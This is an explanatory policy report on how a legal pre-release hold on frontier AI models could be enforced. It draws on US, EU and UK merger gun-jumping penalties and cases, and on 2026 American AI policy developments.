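# Enforcing a pre-release AI hold against premature release

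## What a pre-release hold is and where the law stands

A pre-release hold is a set period during which a developer must not release a new artificial intelligence model, so that a government body can examine it. Proposals for holds concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. A handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models. As of early December 2026, no federal law in the United States imposes a hold. OpenAI has restricted a launch there at the government's request, and Anthropic has delayed one on its own initiative, but a company that refused to wait would face no fine.

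A hold starts when the developer tells the reviewing body that a model is nearly ready and gives the body's testers access to it. The testers check whether the model can do things that would endanger the public, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. They compare the results with a threshold and report them to the developer, which may use the remaining time to strengthen its safeguards. The outcome depends on how legislators draft the rule. Under a weak version, the developer may launch when the hold expires, regardless of what the testers found. Under a stronger one, the reviewing body can extend the hold or forbid the launch.

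A developer can breach a hold in three ways. It can release the model without notifying the reviewing body, so the hold never starts. It can notify the body but release the model before the hold ends. Or it can release the model despite an order forbidding the launch. The term "premature release" covers the first two.

If a 30-day hold runs from March 1 through March 30, a developer that launches on March 21 is ten days early, and the authority can prove it from its own records. A developer that launches without notifying anyone is harder to deal with. Its hold never began, so it has no end date, and a daily fine has no obvious point at which to stop. That developer may also have an honest defence, such as that the model is only a modest update of an older one and needed no hold. A developer that defies an order has the least room for excuses. If the order is an injunction, a court's command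 to do or not do something, the judge can punish disobedience as contempt.

Competition law has long punished companies that act during a waiting period, and its merger rules are the best-developed body of law on the subject. In many countries, companies planning a large merger must notify an authority and wait. Completing the deal or taking control of the target before the waiting period ends or clearance arrives is called gun-jumping. American law fines companies for each day of violation, while European and British law cap fines at a percentage of yearly turnover.

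### Hosted models and published weights

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, a list of often hundreds of billions of numbers that training has adjusted until the model gives useful answers. The weights are stored in computer files, and anyone who has the files and enough computing power can run the model without further help from the company that built it. This distinguishes AI models from mergers and from most products that governments review before sale.

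In a hosted release, the developer keeps the model on its own computers or those of a partner, such as a cloud company. Users send requests and receive answers but never get a copy of the weights. The developer can therefore switch the model off within minutes, for one customer or for everyone. If a court or an agency finds that the launch came too early and orders the model withdrawn, the developer can carry out the order.

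An open-weight release means publishing a model's weights for download, so anyone can keep, run and alter a copy. The developer can take down its download page, and a court can order other websites to do the same, but the release cannot be undone because neither step removes the copies on private machines around the world. People who have a copy can also retrain it and strip out the training that made it refuse dangerous requests.

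Switching off a hosted model stops further use but does not undo earlier use. A customer who spent ten days using the model to find flaws in other people's software still has the list. A rival may have collected enough of the model's answers to train an imitation, a practice known as distillation. So even a hosted premature release can do lasting harm, depending on what people did with the model before it was switched off. The authority can at least stop that harm from growing.

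### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It is the closest thing to a hold in American federal policy, but it lacks a hold's central element, a duty to wait.

The order gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process, which tests how well AI models can attack computer systems, and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which benchmark score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to share it with its first outside partners.

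"Up to" 30 days sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer could offer the government three days, or none, and still be within the terms. The period also counts backwards from a launch date that the developer chooses, whereas a merger waiting period counts forwards from the day of the filing and ends at a time set by law. A bad test result has no set consequence either, since the order gives no official the power to object to a launch.

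Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so agencies cannot use it to make the scheme mandatory on their own, though Congress remains free to legislate. The order sets no penalties for developers. Its only passage on enforcement directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which concerns what users do after a release. A closing clause provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a developer could not sue to hold officials to the 30-day limit.

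The law firm Fenwick, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, notes that an earlier draft had a 90-day review period, which the signed version cut to 30. The public can still wait more than 30 days for a model, because general release usually follows a period of partner access. Fenwick also notes that the federal government is a significant customer of many of these companies. The order's pressure may come mainly from this, because a company that sells to federal agencies has reason to stay on good terms with them. A company with no federal business, or one based abroad, has much less reason to do so.

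*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the framework's completion in early August. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reported that the White House had still not published it on September 10. A voluntary scheme can work with a secret threshold and unpublished terms, but fines would be hard to enforce that way, because American courts expect people to have fair notice of a rule before they are fined for breaking it. Congress could solve this without publishing the tests, for example by having the NSA tell each developer in writing that its model is covered, and starting the hold from that letter.

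### Waiting without a law

The government began asking for restraint before the framework existed. In late June 2026, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026). OpenAI announced on June 26 that it was restricting the release at the administration's request, and hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

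Approval of individual customers goes well beyond the order, which describes only developers and officials working together to choose early partners. In effect, the two companies accepted a form of preclearance that the order does not authorise anyone to require. This is decent evidence that a hold can operate in practice, at least for hosted models from large American companies, but it tells us little about enforcement because neither company tested what would happen if it refused.

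On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Chief executive Dario Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Although the delay is longer than the order's 30 days, it is not a hold in the legal sense, because Anthropic set the period itself and can lengthen or end it without answering to any outside authority.

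The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the administration's new term for AI, rests on the same kind of self-restraint. Trump signed it on September 29, 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026) set out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page text lists four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

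- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the others

None of the four measures is a hold. The outside auditor comes closest, but it assesses whether the company's controls work, and nothing in the list requires the company to withhold a model until the auditor finishes. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices,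 and stated that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### The stalled talks in the Senate

Congress would have to create any duty to wait that carries a penalty, and for about three weeks in September 2026 such a duty looked possible. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. The draft contained a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026), citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist, reported that negotiators were debating whether to give the commerce secretary the power to demand proof that developers were taking such steps.

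The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, and the draft would have overridden state AI laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A blocking power is weak without a hold, because officials can block a launch only if they hear of it in time and know enough about the model to justify the decision. A hold gives them that time and knowledge, but without a blocking power it only postpones the launch of a model that the testers found dangerous. Overriding state law makes careful drafting more important, since a weak federal penalty could then be the only one available.

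By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to both lead negotiators, Republican Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said that the two parties did not yet agree on the bill and that any markup, the session in which a committee amends and votes on a bill, would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. Those weeks are now running out, and a bill that has not passed when the old Congress ends has to start again.

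### What enforcement has to settle

If the talks had produced a law with a hold, setting the hold's length would have been the easy part. Legislators who want developers to obey a hold must also define what counts as a release. Sale to the public plainly does. It is less clear whether a hold should forbid use by the developer's own staff, a trial with twenty chosen customers, or a test version that appears on a public website under a false name. If the definition is too narrow, developers could effectively launch a model during the hold, but if it is too broad, it could stop the outside testing that makes a model safer.

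Somebody must also be liable for a premature release. It is easy to decide who is liable when a single company launches a hosted model. It is harder when a cloud partner opens access too soon, an employee publishes the weights against instructions, or a thief steals them from a developer that was waiting as the law required.

The fine needs accrual rules, which set when a daily penalty starts, when it stops and what it counts. For the developer that launched on March 21, the penalty might stop when the developer withdraws the model, or on March 30, when the hold would have expired anyway. If the penalty stops when the hold expires, a developer owes at most the daily rate multiplied by the days of the hold it skipped, so a company can calculate the maximum fine in advance and decide to pay it.

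All of these rules work poorly once a model's weights are published. The developer cannot end the violation by withdrawing the model, so a daily fine either stops at an arbitrary date or runs forever, and by the next morning there is almost nothing left for an injunction to forbid. Enforcement then has to rely on either a penalty large enough to deter the release or measures that keep the weights from getting out.

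## Daily fines for gun-jumping in United States merger law

The American rules on gun-jumping come from the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. Before then, antitrust officials could sue to stop a harmful merger, but they rarely had the chance until the companies had already combined, as the Department of Justice (2025) noted in its complaint against the investment firm KKR. The act requires companies to report large deals in advance and wait, usually 30 days, while officials decide whether to sue. A hold on AI models would serve much the same purpose, and Congress could easily borrow the act's penalty clause for it.

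### The penalty clause

The act, section 18a of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, requires both companies in a deal above a certain size to notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share the work of merger review. The 30-day waiting period begins when the agencies receive the completed filings. During that period, either agency can demand more information and extend the wait for up to 30 days after the companies supply it. Any longer extension requires a court order. The agencies can also end the wait early.

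Subsection (g)(1) sets the fine for "any person, or any officer, director, or partner thereof" who fails to comply with the section, and "person" includes companies. The buyer and the seller both have a duty to wait, so the government can fine both. The clause requires no proof of intent, although the agencies are often lenient about a first, accidental failure to file. The fine applies even if the merger is harmless. If an AI law worked the same way, a developer could not defend a premature release by showing that the model was safe.

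The clause lets the government pursue executives personally, but in its recent cases against KKR and a group of oil companies, it sued only companies and funds. FindLaw's *Recent Penalties for HSR Non-Compliance* describes a 1997 settlement in which an executive, the head of Figgie International, paid $150,000. He paid because he was himself the buyer and had not reported the purchase, so the case is little help in predicting whether an executive would pay for a decision made on a company's behalf.

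Only the federal government can sue under the act, even if gun-jumping loses a customer or competitor money. The FTC cannot impose the fine itself, so it refers a case to the Justice Department, which files a civil suit in federal court. The act caps the daily fine with the words "not more than" and sets no minimum. A judge can decide the actual sum, but the parties far more often agree on it in a settlement.

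Under subsection (g)(2), if a company substantially fails to notify the agencies or to answer their request for information, a court may also order it to comply and must extend the waiting period until it does (with an exception for some takeover bids). The court may grant "other equitable relief" too, such as an injunction. Because these powers depend on a failure to file or to answer, the subsection does not, on its face, reach a company that files everything properly and then takes control before the waiting period ends. The government has dealt with such companies mainly through settlements, in which they accept restrictions on their future conduct. Anyone drafting an AI hold should close this gap, because the power to order a developer to switch off a model is more useful than the power to order a notification.

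### When the count starts and stops

The fine accrues "for each day during which such person is in violation", but the act does not define the first or last day. In practice, the count starts when the buyer gains beneficial ownership, meaning the practical control, risks and rewards of owning the business, regardless of the official closing date. Signs of beneficial ownership include making the target's everyday decisions, seeing its confidential prices and bearing its losses.

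The last day for which a company can be fined depends on what it did wrong. If it filed but took control too soon, the fines stop when it gives control back or the waiting period ends. If it never filed, the waiting period never began, so its end cannot stop the fines. According to FindLaw, the piston makers Mahle and Metal Leve paid the maximum in a settlement that counted every day from the acquisition until they filed a notification the FTC would accept.

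In the KKR case, the Justice Department extended this reasoning to defective filings. It argued that the waiting period starts only when both sides have submitted complete notifications, so a company that leaves out required documents and closes its deal is in violation from the day of closing. It counted a total of more than 10,000 days of violation across 16 deals in about four years.

The same rule would determine the fine for an AI developer whose hold never began. At the act's current maximum of $53,088 a day, the developer in the earlier example, which notified the authority but launched ten days early, would owe at most $530,880. If a developer notified nobody, its fine would keep growing until it did, and the maximum would reach about $19.4 million after a year. A developer that gave the testers a weaker model than the one it launched could be treated the same way, because its notification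 was never complete.

So the accrual rule gives developers a good reason to notify, but much less reason to wait afterwards. A developer that notified the authority and launched the same day would face a maximum of about $1.6 million for the full 30 days. Under the act, the daily fine is multiplied by the number of days, violators and deals, but doesn't depend on how many customers a company gained or how much harm it did.

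### From $10,000 to $53,088

Congress set the maximum daily fine at $10,000 in 1976, and forty years later it had reached only $16,000. A 2015 law then required federal agencies to bring their civil fines up to date and adjust them for inflation every year. The maximum rose to $40,000 in August 2016 (Schulte Roth & Zabel, *HSR Act Update*, 2016), $42,530 in 2019 (Troutman, *HSR Violation Civil Penalties Increased to $42,530 Per Day*, 2019), and $51,744 by 2024 (Mintz, 2024). In 2025 it rose to $53,088. American consumer prices have risen more than fivefold since 1976, so the 2025 maximum is worth roughly as much as the original $10,000.

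The daily fine did not rise in 2026. The 2015 law ties each year's adjustment to the consumer price index for the previous October, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not produce an index for October 2025 because of the government shutdown. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, a memorandum from the White House budget office, Vought (2026) told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts. He reasoned that the law provides no other way to calculate the adjustment, and that improvising one would invite lawsuits. The freeze makes little difference, since the previous year's increase was only $1,344 a day, but a new law could avoid the problem by naming a substitute index.

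The maximum daily fine is also the same for every company, whether it is buying a $150 million business or a $50 billion one. European fines based on turnover increase with the size of the company.

### The record gun-jumping case

On July 26, 2021, the oil producer Verdun agreed to buy a competitor, EP Energy, for $1.445 billion. Verdun's sister company XCL, which had the same management, was to take over EP's wells in Utah. The companies notified the agencies as the law required. But the purchase agreement gave the buyers immediate control over much of EP's business, according to the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties and Equitable Relief* (2025).

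EP needed the buyers' approval for any operation expected to cost more than $250,000, a low figure in oil drilling, and for hiring field staff. On the afternoon of the signing, an EP executive emailed XCL asking it to confirm an instruction to "shut down all currently planned fracs until after the close". Fracs are the fracturing jobs that bring new wells into production. The executive warned that EP had already sold more oil than it could now deliver. XCL confirmed the instruction and agreed to bear the cost of the shortfall.

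The buyers also received daily reports on EP's operations. XCL employees dealt directly with EP's customers and arranged replacement oil for them. Verdun told EP to raise its prices for some customers in Texas, and EP did. EP ran short of oil in Utah in September and October 2021, while fuel prices were rising nationwide.

XCL let EP resume drilling around August 17, after the companies realised that the FTC would investigate the merger in full. This is some evidence that the prospect of close scrutiny can change a company's behaviour before it is fined. The change was only partial, because the buyers kept their approval rights until the companies amended the agreement on October 27. The government counted 94 days, from July 26 through October 27 inclusive. The count ended when the buyers gave up control, even though the waiting period ran until March 25, 2022.

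The companies settled in January 2025 without admitting the allegations. They agreed to pay $5,684,377, which the FTC called the largest penalty ever imposed for gun-jumping in the United States. Under the Department of Justice's *[Proposed] Final Judgment* (2025), XCL and Verdun jointly owed half, $2,842,188.50, and EP owed the other half. Verdun owned EP by then, so the buyers' group bore the cost of both halves.

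The legal maximum depends on how many violators a court would have counted. The settlement used the 2024 rate of $51,744 a day, or about $4.9 million for one violator over 94 days. The companies paid more than that, so the government must have counted at least two. If XCL and Verdun count as one violator and EP as another, the maximum was about $9.7 million and the companies paid 58% of it. If all three count separately, the maximum was about $14.6 million and they paid 39%. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that the government accepted less than the maximum partly because the companies were willing to settle, which avoided a long investigation and trial.

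The penalty was about 0.4% of the deal price. The buyers' bid depended on getting early control, and XCL's executives wrote during the negotiations that they were "unable to move off this point". Nobody has published an estimate of what 94 days of control were worth to the buyers, so it is impossible to say whether the benefit exceeded the penalty. It would have for a buyer who valued early control at half a percent of the purchase price.

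For ten years, the settlement also forbids the companies to take control of a target during a waiting period and requires them to appoint a compliance officer, train staff and open their records to inspectors. A repeat violation in that period would be contempt of court as well as a breach of the act. Separately, the FTC had made the companies sell all of EP's Utah business as a condition of the merger. That was probably a bigger loss than the fine, but it addressed the FTC's concerns about competition, and the companies might well have had to sell even if they had observed the waiting period.

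### Other settlements

XCL's penalty was only slightly larger than the previous record. In 2003, Gemstar-TV Guide, a maker of on-screen television guides, paid $5.67 million because its two predecessor companies had divided up customers and coordinated prices before they merged in 2000. Adjusted for inflation, Gemstar's penalty is much larger than XCL's.

In the 2014 case against Flakeboard, a maker of wood panels, the government recovered profits as well as fines. Flakeboard had agreed to buy mills from a competitor, SierraPine, which closed one of them and steered its customers to Flakeboard before the waiting period ended. The two companies paid a total of $3.8 million in civil penalties, and Flakeboard also gave up $1.15 million in profits. The recovery of profits is more interesting for AI because the amount depended on what the company had gained, not on the number of days. The government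 could demand it because gun-jumping between competitors can also violate the Sherman Act, the general law against agreements that restrain competition. An AI law would need its own provision for recovering profits, since a developer that launches early by itself has made no agreement with a competitor.

A company can also gain control in less obvious ways, such as through a contract. PYMNTS's *US DOJ Challenges Illegal Antitrust Gun Jumping in Energy Transaction* reported that the Justice Department sued Duke Energy for gaining control of a power plant before filing its notification. Duke did so through a tolling agreement, a contract to supply the plant's fuel and take its electricity.

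Legends Hospitality, which manages sports and entertainment venues, paid a $3.5 million penalty in 2024, about 0.15% of the $2.3 billion it had agreed to pay for a competitor, ASM Global. Legends had earlier won a contract to run a California arena that ASM was managing, but it let ASM keep running the arena. Baker Botts' *DOJ Obtains $3.5 Million Civil Penalty and Appoints Antitrust Compliance Officer* suggested that the case might signal closer scrutiny of what companies do before closing, and the XCL settlement followed five months later.

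The two large penalties of 2026 were for missing or defective filings rather than early control. In July the FTC announced that Edwards Lifesciences, which makes heart valves, had agreed to pay $10 million and Genesis MedTech $2 million over the sale of a Genesis subsidiary, JC Medical. At the time, companies had to report deals worth more than $119.5 million. Edwards paid $115 million up front for JC Medical and invested another $25 million in Genesis alongside the purchase. The FTC alleged that the companies had split the deal to avoid a review. Both companies denied wrongdoing.

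This case is the closest parallel in merger law to a developer that launches a model without notifying anyone. Edwards and Genesis paid about 8.6% of the $140 million involved, a far larger share than XCL, Verdun and EP paid. Even so, Wiggin and Dana's *Recent Significant Federal Merger Enforcement Developments* judged that they could have faced a far greater penalty in court. The case also shows how a fixed threshold gives companies a reason to structure their deals to fall just below it. An AI developer could similarly keep a model just below the threshold if a hold applied only above a certain test score or amount of computing power.

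In a settlement announced in August 2026, KKR agreed to pay $250 million, more than 20 times any earlier penalty under the act, according to Nixon Peabody's *Private equity firm KKR to pay $250M for alleged HSR Act violations* (2026). The government alleged that KKR had left required documents out of its filings for at least ten deals, altered documents for at least eight and made no filing at all for at least two. Some deals fell into more than one group. One employee wrote, "I've always been told less is more," in an exchange about which documents to submit.

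The government had sought the maximum penalty, more than $650 million, and KKR paid at most 38% of that. The payment was about 1% of the deals' total value, which Claims Journal (2026) reported as over $24.7 billion. Under the Department of Justice's *Stipulation and Order* (2026), the final judgment will also settle every claim over the firm's merger filings from before the lawsuit, including claims over any violations the government had not found.

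Daily fines can reach hundreds of millions of dollars, but KKR's did so only because 16 violations ran at the same time, many of them for years. A company that released a single AI model ten days early would face a far smaller fine.

### Few cases, and two ways to read them

Gun-jumping cases are rare. Those described here usually ended in settlements below the maximum fine, and several came long after the conduct. XCL and Verdun gave up control of EP in October 2021, and the government sued in January 2025. Gemstar's penalty also came about three years after the conduct. The Flakeboard and Legends cases were faster, with lawsuits filed less than a year after the deals were signed. But a 30-day AI hold would have expired long before even the fastest of these cases began, so a fine could only punish a premature release afterwards, and stopping one would require an injunction within days.

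There may be few cases because companies obey the law. Merging companies usually have antitrust lawyers, and they need the goodwill of the officials who can sue to block the deal. A fine of $53,088 a day might then be only a minor reason to wait. If so, modest fines could also be enough for an AI hold enforced by an agency with real power over the launch.

The fines may not always deter violations. The FTC alleged that Mahle and Metal Leve had weighed the cost of complying against the risk of a penalty and chosen not to file. Detection also seems to depend on officials having another reason to look. The FTC was already investigating the EP merger on competition grounds. Edwards bought JC Medical and tried to buy its only competitor a day later, which led to a lawsuit to block the second purchase. Officials became suspicious of KKR because it had submitted only two internal documents for one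 deal. A company that jumped the gun in a merger with no competition problem might never attract attention.

KKR's record gives a rough idea of what officials can find when they investigate a company closely. The firm had to make more than 100 filings from 2021 onwards, and the government found failures in at least 16 deals from just two of those years. KKR is not a typical company, though. Investigators chose it because something looked wrong, and most of its failures concerned documents. Early control may also have been more common than the number of cases suggests. In the XCL case, the Department of Justice warned that agreements giving a buyer some of an owner's powers may be illegal "even if common in an industry". Gibson Dunn (2025) responded by advising buyers of oil and gas assets to have lawyers check whether their contracts interfered with the seller's ordinary business.

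Random audits would be the best way to find out whether the shortage of cases reflects compliance. Officials could pick completed mergers by lot, including harmless ones, and check the contracts and emails from the waiting period for violations. The maximum daily fine rose from $16,000 to $40,000 in 2016. If companies had been ignoring the rule because fines were low, audits should find fewer violations in deals made after the increase. An easier check would be to count how many of the merger agreements that public companies publish give the buyer a say in the target's everyday decisions.

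For AI, the answer would depend on the type of release. A public launch is visible the same day, so an authority would know about nearly every early one. A year without any would be good evidence that developers were waiting. A developer could much more easily hide that it had given a few customers private access or removed its worst test results. To detect either, an authority would need the right to inspect a developer's records without first suspecting a violation.

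## Turnover fines and orders to unwind in European and British merger control

In the European Union, the maximum fine for gun-jumping depends on the size of the company, not on how many days the violation lasted. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reviews large mergers and sets the fine without going to court first. It can also order companies to undo a completed merger.

### What the EU Merger Regulation provides

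Article 7 of the EU Merger Regulation, *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), imposes a standstill obligation. A merger covered by the regulation "shall not be implemented" before the companies notify it or "until it has been declared compatible with the common market". The duty to wait therefore ends with a decision, not on a fixed date. The European Commission has 25 working days for a first review and usually up to 90 more for an in-depth one. If it misses a deadline, the merger counts as approved.

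Companies can ask for an exemption from the wait, and the Commission considers how the delay affects them and others, as well as the threat to competition. An AI hold might need a similar exemption, such as for a model that network defenders urgently need. Article 7 also makes the legal validity of an early merger depend on the Commission's later decision. An AI law could borrow from this by letting customers cancel contracts for a model launched too early, which would cost the developer money even if the authority did nothing.

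Article 14 allows fines "not exceeding 10 % of the aggregate turnover of the undertaking concerned" if a company breaches the standstill "either intentionally or negligently". Turnover means the whole group's worldwide sales in the previous financial year, so a company cannot reduce its fine by acting through a small subsidiary. The Commission must consider the "nature, gravity and duration" of the breach. Failing to notify is a separate offence with the same 10% cap, and supplying misleading information carries a fine of up to 1%.

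Under Article 8, if the Commission prohibits a merger that the companies have already completed, it can require them to "dissolve the concentration" ("concentration" is the regulation's term for a merger). If that would not restore the earlier situation, the Commission can take "any other measure appropriate to achieve such restoration as far as possible". It can also impose interim measures while reviewing the merger, in urgent cases before hearing the companies.

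The EU also has a daily penalty, but it enforces orders like these and not the standstill itself. Article 15 allows up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each working day of delay, from a date the Commission sets. A company with yearly sales of €4.3 billion would owe up to about €590,000 a day, more than ten times the American maximum.

### Fines for mergers that won approval

In its three best-known cases before 2023, the Commission fined companies over mergers it eventually approved. Marine Harvest, a Norwegian salmon farmer, bought 48.5% of its competitor Morpol in December 2012 but did not notify the Commission until the following August. It argued that the regulation's exception for public takeover bids covered the purchase because it later bid for the remaining shares. In 2014 the Commission fined it €20 million, half for failing to notify and half for failing to wait for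 approval. The company objected that this punished it twice for one act, but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld both fines in 2020. A developer that launched a model without starting its hold could face the same double penalty if an AI law listed starting the hold and completing it as separate duties.

Canon tried to avoid the standstill by using an intermediary. In 2016 it wanted to buy Toshiba's medical equipment business, and Toshiba needed the money quickly. An interim buyer paid €800 for 95% of the shares, while Canon paid €5.28 billion for the other 5% and for options on the rest. Canon exercised the options only after regulators approved the merger. The Commission treated the two steps as one merger and fined Canon €28 million in 2019, roughly 0.1% of its yearly sales. Canon challenged the fine, relying on an earlier ruling about the accountants Ernst & Young that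 limits which partial steps breach the standstill, but the General Court, which hears challenges to Commission decisions, upheld it in 2022. An AI developer might similarly try to launch through a partner, so a hold should cover anyone who releases the model on the developer's behalf.

The telecoms group Altice behaved much like XCL and Verdun in the American oil case. Its agreement to buy PT Portugal for €7.4 billion gave it a veto over some of the target's ordinary business, and it gave instructions about a marketing campaign before the Commission had approved the deal. In 2018 the Commission fined it €124.5 million, a record at the time according to Davis Polk's *European Commission imposes highest ever gun-jumping fine* (2023). The fine was about 1.7% of the deal price, compared with 0.4% in the XCL case. The EU courts later cut the total to about €115 million by reducing the part for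 failing to notify in time, partly because Altice had told the Commission about the deal before signing it.

### Illumina and Grail

In September 2020 Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, announced that it would buy Grail, a developer of blood tests for early cancer detection. Grail's competitors needed Illumina's machines, and the European Commission worried that Illumina would use this to hold them back. But Grail had no sales anywhere in the world, so the deal fell below the thresholds for review by the EU and its member states. After a complaint, the Commission invited member states to refer the deal to it anyway, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024). France made the request, and five other countries joined it.

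The Commission accepted the referral on April 19, 2021, which triggered the standstill. Illumina challenged the Commission's jurisdiction in court nine days later but notified the deal in June. The Commission opened an in-depth investigation on July 22. On August 18, during that investigation, Illumina announced that it had completed the purchase and promised to keep Grail separate. According to PYMNTS's *Illumina Closes $8B Grail Merger Despite EU Probe*, Illumina also predicted that the Commission would try to fine it 10% of its turnover.

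The Commission took ten weeks to respond with interim measures. The European Commission's *Commission decision withdrawing decisions in cases M.10188* (2024) describes the terms. Illumina had to run Grail as a separate company and keep it viable, the two could share almost no confidential information, and Grail had to prepare for a possible sale. The Commission prohibited the merger in September 2022 and renewed the measures the next month. In July 2023 it fined Illumina €432 million, the full 10% of turnover, and Grail a symbolic €1,000. In October 2023 it ordered Illumina to dispose of Grail.

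Illumina completed the spin-off on June 24, 2024, keeping 14.5% of Grail's shares. It lost billions of dollars on its investment, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Top EU Court Annuls European Commission Block of Illumina/Grail Acquisition* (2024). Besides the European order, Illumina had faced an FTC order, issued in April 2023, to sell Grail. An American appeals court set the FTC order aside in December 2023 and sent the case back to the agency, but two days later Illumina announced it would give up Grail.

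On September 3, 2024, ten weeks after the spin-off, the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had never had power to review the deal. The regulation did not allow member states to refer a merger they could not review under their own law. Three days later the Commission withdrew all six of its remaining decisions in the case, including the fine, the prohibition and the order to dispose of Grail.

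### When a company can budget for the fine

The Commission had concluded that Illumina deliberately compared the fine it might face with the fee it would owe if the deal failed, according to the announcement reprinted in riskcompliance.biz's *Illumina and GRAIL fined for implementing their acquisition without prior merger control* (2023). It had also found that Illumina considered the profits it could make from owning Grail early, even if it later had to sell it. JD Supra put the break-up fee at $300 million. Illumina's revenue in 2020, the last full year before it closed the deal, was about $3.2 billion, so a 10% fine would have been only slightly more than the fee. If Illumina thought it had an even chance of defeating the fine in court, closing was much cheaper than paying the fee, even before counting any profit from Grail.

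Illumina gave a different explanation for closing, according to Proffitt's *European Commission Levies Record Fines on Illumina, GRAIL Merger* (2023). It said that nothing prevented it from closing in the United States and that the agreement would have expired before the Commission could decide. No court ever ruled on the Commission's finding, because the case failed on jurisdiction. But ten months before the Commission imposed the fine, WilmerHale's *European Commission Blocks Illumina/GRAIL* (2022) reported that Illumina had set aside nearly half a billion dollars for it.

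The cap also weakened Illumina's reason to keep Grail separate after closing. The Commission counted the separation in Illumina's favour, but its announcement indicates that it would still have set a higher fine if the law had allowed one, so the separation did not lower the fine. An AI developer whose fine had already reached the cap would similarly save nothing by limiting access to its model, unless it also faced a daily penalty or an order to withdraw.

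Still, JD Supra described this as the only time that companies had deliberately completed a merger during a Commission review. A 10% cap seems to be enough to deter nearly every company, at least when the Commission can also order a sale. Illumina was unusual because it faced a large fee for waiting and had good grounds to dispute the Commission's authority.

### When the hold itself was unlawful

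Illumina escaped the fine because the Commission had exceeded its powers by reviewing a deal below the thresholds. The Court of Justice called those thresholds "an important guarantee of foreseeability and legal certainty" for companies. An AI authority could make the same mistake by imposing a hold on a model that worried its officials but fell below the law's capability threshold. If a court later struck down the hold, the developer would probably escape the fine for breaking it.

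The authority might then owe damages itself. *Grail seeks EU damages, costs over illegal veto on Illumina deal* (Crofts, 2026) reported that Grail sued the Commission for damages over its decision to review the merger. A developer that lost several weeks of sales to an unlawful hold could bring a similar claim if the law allowed it.

Illumina waited more than three years for a final ruling on jurisdiction. A court would need to settle such a dispute within days for a developer to be able to challenge a 30-day hold without breaking it. A court order also protects the authority more than its own decision does. American courts can punish a company for disobeying an injunction even if a higher court later finds the injunction was wrong, provided the first court had jurisdiction.

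The ruling did not affect the Commission's power to fine companies whose mergers it can lawfully review. In 2026 the Commission sent the media group Vivendi further charges over its purchase of Lagardère, according to Euronext's *Vivendi hit with additional EU antitrust charges over Lagardere deal* (2026). In July it opened an investigation into whether the furniture retailer XXXLutz had taken steps towards control of its competitor Porta too early, according to MLex's *XXXLutz may have breached merger rules with Porta deal, EU regulator says* (2026). Both companies could be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

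### British orders to keep companies apart

Britain has no general standstill obligation, and companies may complete most mergers without notifying anyone. However, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can issue an initial enforcement order that makes the buyer keep the two businesses separate while the CMA investigates. The CMA can fine a company up to 5% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the order.

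Facebook, now called Meta, bought Giphy, a library of short animated images, in May 2020, and the CMA issued an order the next month. Facebook had to report regularly on its compliance, but it left out much of the required information, even after repeated warnings and losses in two courts. In October 2021 the CMA fined it £50.5 million, less than 0.1% of its yearly revenue. £50 million of the fine was for deliberately withholding information, and £500,000 was for twice changing its chief compliance officer without consent. The CMA later made Meta sell Giphy, and in 2023 the picture agency Shutterstock bought it for $53 million, compared with the $400 million that Facebook had reportedly paid.

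The CMA could impose the £50 million fine without proving that Facebook had merged the businesses. An AI authority would need the same power if it ordered a developer to restrict a hosted model, because it would depend on the developer's records to know who still had access. A British-style system would spare developers of harmless models from waiting, but the authority would act only after it learned of a release, when customers may already be using the model.

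### Daily and turnover fines compared

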